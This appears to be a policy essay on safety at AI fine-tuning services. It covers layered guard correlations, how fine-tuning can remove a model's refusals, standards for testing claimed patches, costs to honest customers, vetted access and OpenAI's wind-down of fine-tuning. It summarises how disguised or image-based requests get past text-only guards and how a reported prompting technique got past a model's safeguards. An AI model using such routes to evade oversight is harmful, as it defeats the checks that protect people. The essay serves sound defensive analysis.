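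Advice to layer safeguards often assumes that they make different mistakes. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, August 2026) tested this assumption on seven safeguards around two small chat models. The study used prompt attacks and no fine-tuning, so its results apply more to monitoring than to the checks before it.

On Vicuna-7B, the main model tested, the attack succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguards. A guard model, a separate classifier of harmful text, cut this to 3%. One other safeguard lowered it to 65%, and the remaining five made no measurable difference. A second, differently designed attack succeeded 19% of the time against the same guard, although it made only about a thirtieth as many attempts. A provider that relied only on the first test would have greatly overestimated its best safeguard.

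The other six safeguards tended to fail on the same harmful requests, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 between pairs. Much of this overlap arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the average correlation, and even without a safeguard, two runs of the same attack correlated at 0.62. Safeguards with quite different designs can therefore fail on the same requests without sharing a blind spot.

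Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the safeguards in combination. Excluding the guard model, the best single safeguard let the attack succeed on 65% of the harmful requests. Combining all six remaining safeguards lowered that to 57%. The expected rate was 47%, the share of requests that had defeated each of the six separately, so the combination achieved less than half of the expected improvement. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member.

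Combining the safeguards also led to more refusals of harmless requests than expected. The model alone refused 8% of a set of harmless requests. When the researchers tested the seven safeguards separately, 60% of the requests were refused under at least one of them. With all seven in place, 83% were refused. Some safeguards alter the prompt or the way the model writes its answer, and in combination they produced refusals that no single one did.

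These figures come from two older 7-billion-parameter models and a design in which any one safeguard could block a request. Layers can evidently work much better, as in Anthropic's system, where the second stage can clear the first one's false alarms. But a provider can't learn how well its layers work together by testing each one separately and multiplying the miss rates.

### When the model beneath stops refusing

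A defended system can decline a request because its guard blocks it or because the model refuses, and published safety test results usually add the two together. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) separates them. The guard's share of refusals is G/(G + M), where G is the number of requests the guard blocks and M is the number the guard lets through but the model refuses.

When researchers tested disguised requests, one guard blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 and the model refused another 34 to 44, so the guard accounted for 41 to 45% of the requests stopped. Its share fell to zero when the request arrived as an image, which the text-only guard could not read. It rose to 99% when the researchers gave the guard the plain request behind the disguise, which no guard in real use would have. The guard's share changed because the researchers changed what it could read.

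The split matters to a fine-tuning provider because fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals. In the case with 28 blocks and 34 refusals, the system declines 62 of 100 requests. If a customer's training eliminates the refusals, the system declines only 28, even though the guard works exactly as before. Likewise, in the formula for two checks, setting p₂ to 1 leaves a joint miss rate of p₁.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues came close to showing this directly in tests on two models. The first model refused most of the image requests by itself. The system declined 91 of 100 requests with a text-only guard and 100 of 100 with a guard that could read images, so the two guards looked similar, but the model had refused all 91 and the text-only guard had blocked none of them. The second model answered many such requests, and the attack on it succeeded 60% of the time with no guard, 59% and 61% with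 two text-only guards, and 2% with the guard that could read images.

The share counts refusals, not the harm a guard prevents, and the experiments involved no fine-tuning. Even so, a provider should test its filters and monitors around a model that has lost its refusals, which it can make for this purpose. A test around the original model credits the filters and monitors with the model's own refusals, which a customer's training may remove.

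### What would show that a route is closed

If a provider claims to have closed a whole route and not just the reported case, it should state the claim precisely enough that a test could prove it wrong. Carlini and colleagues recommend specifying the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. For a fine-tuning service, that would mean naming the base models, kinds of file, maximum amount of training and number of attempts that the claim covers.

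The testers should include people who did not design the patch. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs (2024)* presented TAR as the first method to withstand its designers' own rigorous attacks. Zloczower and colleagues summarise later tests that overturned the paper's conclusions by changing details such as the random seed or the training software. Hossain and colleagues found that the published TAR model scored about 0.18 on a knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. They cite a review in which designers often reported that their defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers found that the best defences withstood several hundred.

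Each test job should run to the limit the service allows, including any successive jobs on the same model. Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring harmfulness and general ability throughout training, and training an undefended model the same way for comparison. A single measurement at the end of a short run cannot show whether a defence prevents harm or only delays it. Several runs with different random seeds would show whether a good result was luck.

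Testers should also submit their jobs, including some honest ones, to the whole service with its screening, protected training, final test and monitoring switched on. Experiments so far cover parts of this. Zloczower and colleagues tested hardened models without a host's other controls. Alotaibi and Ahmed did test layered controls, but their experiments didn't include fine-tuning.

If 60 new harmful fine-tuning jobs all failed, a provider could be 95% confident that at most about 5% of similar jobs would succeed. With 300, the limit would be about 1%. As with lists of test requests, these limits apply only to similar cases, so the provider should also report how long people searched for an exception and what they knew about the patch. It would have to repeat the tests whenever it introduced a new base model, allowed longer training or changed a filter, because any of these would change which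 jobs the patch has to cover.

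## What honest customers lose when the rules tighten

A provider can always make a fine-tuning service safer by accepting fewer jobs. Honest customers submit nearly all of the jobs, so they lose the most when it does. How much they lose depends on why they wanted to fine-tune a model.

### What customers want from training

Most customers fine-tune for reasons that have little to do with refusal, such as getting a certain tone or output format. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) lists faster answers, better accuracy and lower cost as the usual aims. C# Corner's *Microsoft Introduces New Fine-Tuning Models and Techniques in Azure AI Foundry* adds distillation, in which a customer trains a small, cheap model on a larger one's answers. Others want specialist knowledge. DraftWise, a legal technology start-up, used its own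 legal data to train OpenAI models to draft and review contracts, according to Microsoft, which hosted the training.

A few kinds of customer do need to change what the model refuses, though not all in the same way. A content moderator needs a model that will label violent threats, but doesn't need one that will write them. A penetration tester, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, may need working attack code. A biomedical researcher may need detailed answers about pathogens and poisons.

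The moderator is the easiest of these customers to serve. A data screen will flag the training file, but the finished model only has to produce labels, so a provider could accept the file and focus on testing the model. The tester and the researcher are harder to serve because they want the answers that safety training suppresses.

### The same file for two purposes

Some legitimate research looks dangerous because it involves real hazards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic adds that sophisticated malicious users know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

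A filter that looks only at content gives identical files the same score, whoever sent them. Suppose 1,000 customers submit indistinguishable files about malware, 990 of them from security firms and 10 from criminals. At any threshold, the provider accepts all 1,000 files or rejects them all. If it also checked identities, and the check passed 90% of the firms and 10% of the criminals, it would accept 891 firms and one criminal. No content threshold could separate the two groups as well, though the 99 rejected firms would have a fair complaint.

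Some real files have an obvious purpose, so screening the data is still worthwhile, but it cannot settle the ambiguous cases. OpenAI takes a similar view of cybersecurity in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), writing that "risk isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user and the level of access.

### Complaints from blocked customers

In two threads on OpenAI's developer forum, customers describe disputed rejections involving the GPT-4.1 family, which was released in April 2025.

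In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer whose file OpenAI had rejected as unsafe described the content as clean and fully compliant. The customer had run the entries through OpenAI's own moderation model at a threshold of 0.001, low enough to flag even very faint signs of a violation, and got no flags. The same file trained GPT-3.5 without any problem, but OpenAI rejected it for three GPT-4.1 models and all the GPT-4o models. Another customer replied, complaining about investing time and money in a dataset that OpenAI blocked a month later.

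The customer in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* was training on data analysis questions, each paired with a plan of steps. The dataset had first produced a model that passed, then one that failed. The reply that announced OpenAI's update also said that new jobs should work and advised waiting a day or two before retrying a rejected job.

These individual reports can't be used to estimate an error rate, because customers whose jobs went through had no reason to post. Other forum users also could not inspect the files, and a clean moderation scan does not show that a file is safe, since a file can pass every content filter and still weaken refusal. The failed safety test is better evidence of a mistake, because OpenAI responded by changing its system.

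The rejection notice in the first case did not list the offending entries. Listing them would help an honest customer fix the file but would also show a malicious customer what to change.

### Stricter thresholds and human review

Anthropic's recent experience suggests how stricter safeguards can affect honest customers, although it involved requests to a model, not fine-tuning jobs. In June 2026, the US government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to prompt Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest general-purpose model, to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop this. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

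This patch addressed a single reported case, and it inconvenienced programmers with no interest in attacks. Its benefit was also modest, because the technique gave attackers little new. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which makes it harder for a disguised request to get dangerous help. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. Fable 5 launched with a margin so wide that it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. An August update cut these diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. In the next version, described in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the cybersecurity safeguards intervened about 60% less often in an average coding session. Part of that drop came from letting users look for software vulnerabilities, which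 is close to what the June patch had blocked.

Better classifiers therefore reversed much of the loss, mostly for people with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results or code. The classifiers had become better at separating harmless requests from ambiguous ones, but they still blocked the ambiguous ones. After the August update, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable model, and Fable 5.1 still diverts penetration testing.

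A fine-tuning customer can be worse off than these users, who still get an answer from another model when their question is diverted. If the provider rejects a fine-tuning job, the customer gets no fine-tuned model.

A human reviewer can ask the customer what the model is for, which resolves some cases that a classifier cannot. A provider can probably afford to review the flagged jobs this way, but confidentiality is a bigger obstacle than cost. A training file may contain patients' notes or a law firm's contracts, which the customer may be unwilling or unable to show to the provider's staff.

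For ordinary use, Anthropic addresses the same problem with a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers. The customer stores its data on its own cloud infrastructure, automated monitoring runs there, and by default the customer does any human review itself. This arrangement suits an honest company with a rogue employee, but if the company itself is malicious, the automated monitoring is the only check on it.

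Some mistaken blocks are hard to undo. OpenAI tells developers that once it has blocked an end user of their product, it cannot currently unblock that user's identifier.

### Checking who the customer is

A provider can enforce a rule about who may use a model only if it knows who its users are. On 12 June 2026, after learning of the Amazon report, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including users the controls did not restrict. General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nearly three weeks.

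A provider that checks its customers' identities can offer them different levels of refusal. Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for security professionals, started with automated identity checks for individuals and later added higher tiers for people willing to prove that they do defensive work. In April 2026, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Customers in the highest tiers can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI fine-tuned to refuse less of their work. A security firm can therefore get a model with fewer refusals without submitting a training file, but OpenAI decides which requests the model will still refuse.

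OpenAI still prohibits vetted users from stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without authorisation. It may also limit access for customers who want it to keep no record of their data, and it is particularly concerned about those who reach its models through another company's platform, where it knows less about who they are and what they are doing.

Anthropic built vetted access into its main product line. In November, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two offerings that share one underlying model. Fable 5.2 is available to all users and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for it through the Cyber Verification Program or the Life Sciences Verification Program. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so vetted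 customers pay no extra.

For most work, the difference between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 is small. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. This average is a poor guide to how the safeguards affect any one user, because a virologist might run into them every hour and an accountant might never do so.

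Because both offerings use the same model, Anthropic can vary the safeguards around it by customer and by subject. The life sciences programme loosens only the safeguards that get in the way of professional research. This would be much harder to do through training, because refusals on different subjects seem to share a mechanism inside the model, whereas a biology classifier and a cybersecurity classifier can be separate programs.

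Vetting can also exclude honest customers, such as independent researchers, who may have no organisation to apply through. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the predecessor of Mythos 5.2, only a set of US organisations could use it, which left out laboratories elsewhere that did the same work. Mythos models also come with 30 days of data retention by default, which some customers with confidential data will not accept. Access has since widened in some respects. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, verified organisations can now use several other Claude models through Google's cloud for defensive security work without the default restrictions on dual-use tasks.

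A fine-tuning provider could copy this arrangement by applying protective training to customers' jobs by default and relaxing it for verified security firms and laboratories. It would still need to monitor the finished models, because a verified customer can lose control of an account or employ someone who misuses it.

### Fewer trainable models, then none

A provider can also restrict which models customers may train, as OpenAI had done for some time before it announced that it was closing its fine-tuning service. In the forum thread *With gpt-4o being deprecated*, a customer noted that GPT-5 offered no fine-tuning. According to a customer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, by the time of the announcement customers could use supervised fine-tuning only on GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement learning only on o4-mini.

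Limiting which models customers can fine-tune stops anyone from removing refusals from the strongest ones, but it also leaves honest customers with older models. Customers can face the same problem when the limit has no safety purpose. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a Google customer was running a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in a live product. Google planned to shut that model down in June 2026, and the customer could not yet fine-tune any Gemini 3 model to replace it.

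OpenAI is now closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform altogether. OpenAI gives these dates.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never run fine-tuning can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer create jobs |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer create jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions shut down, along with customers' versions of them |

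Existing custom models keep running until their base models retire, but for the models in the last row, this gives customers only eight more days. A customer who fine-tunes one of those models on 5 January could use the result for nine days. OpenAI announced the retirement on 14 October 2026, giving three months' notice, although its normal minimum for generally available models is six months.

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the withdrawal to developers. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats" and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so fewer customers need fine-tuning. The explanation does not mention safety, and there is no good reason to infer a safety motive.

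The explanation is plausible for customers who wanted a tone or a format, since a good prompt can now supply either. It is less convincing for a moderator with 5,000 labelled posts, because sending them all with every request would be expensive. In 2023, OpenAI's early testers used fine-tuning to shorten their prompts and save money. Laurie Voss of the AI monitoring company Arize, quoted by Sawers, similarly argued that a few companies with their own machine learning teams are training models more than ever, while everyone else now works on the prompts, tools and tests around a model.

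Customers who had relied on the service were less accepting of the decision. One asked in the discussion thread whether the money spent on training a GPT-4.1 mini model had been wasted. Another wrote in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* that the decision hurt the main appeal of using OpenAI. Neither suggested a motive other than a commercial one. Their complaints are a poor measure of demand, just as the forum posts about blocked files are a poor measure of errors.

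### Does withdrawal answer the argument?

From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to create a self-serve fine-tuning job at OpenAI. This will close both the routes that researchers have reported and those that nobody has found, which no patch has done. It doesn't depend on detecting harmful training files, so attackers can't get around it by disguising them. OpenAI's withdrawal is therefore a serious objection to the claim that a provider cannot simply block a route. The claim holds only for a provider that wants to keep offering fine-tuning.

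The objection would be even stronger if OpenAI is right that few customers need fine-tuning. A provider whose customers mostly want a house style could drop the feature without hurting them much. But customers such as DraftWise, which trained on its own data, may lose a lot, and the honest ones lose as much as the malicious ones.

When one company withdraws fine-tuning, other companies can also still offer it. On 20 November 2026, Google Cloud made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available, including continuous tuning, which lets a customer train an already tuned model further. In May 2026, Sawers reported that customers could still fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models.

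Early in 2026, Microsoft promised to let customers fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini until at least the end of September and to run their versions until 31 March 2027, about eleven weeks longer than OpenAI will. For GPT-4.1, it planned to end fine-tuning when the base model retired, which in June it listed for 14 October 2026, and to run customers' versions for another year. If it kept to that schedule, customers can no longer fine-tune GPT-4.1 there, but their existing versions can run until October 2027. A model that has lost its refusals could therefore keep running at Microsoft for nine months after OpenAI's own service ends.

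Open-weight models are even further from OpenAI's control. Customers can train them on Google's cloud, either through a managed service or on rented clusters of processors. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes the managed service, which supports models such as Llama 3.1, and *End-to-end guide* gives a recipe for training the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 on a cluster. Anyone with suitable hardware can also train these models without Google. Open-weight models are becoming better substitutes, too. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing its gap with the United States in AI capability.

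An honest firm that moves from OpenAI to an open-weight model on its own machines can still customise its model, but it no longer has the provider's checks, which might have caught fine-tuning that accidentally removed the model's refusals. Nobody has measured how many of OpenAI's fine-tuning customers have done this, how many have moved to another host, and how many have gone back to writing prompts.
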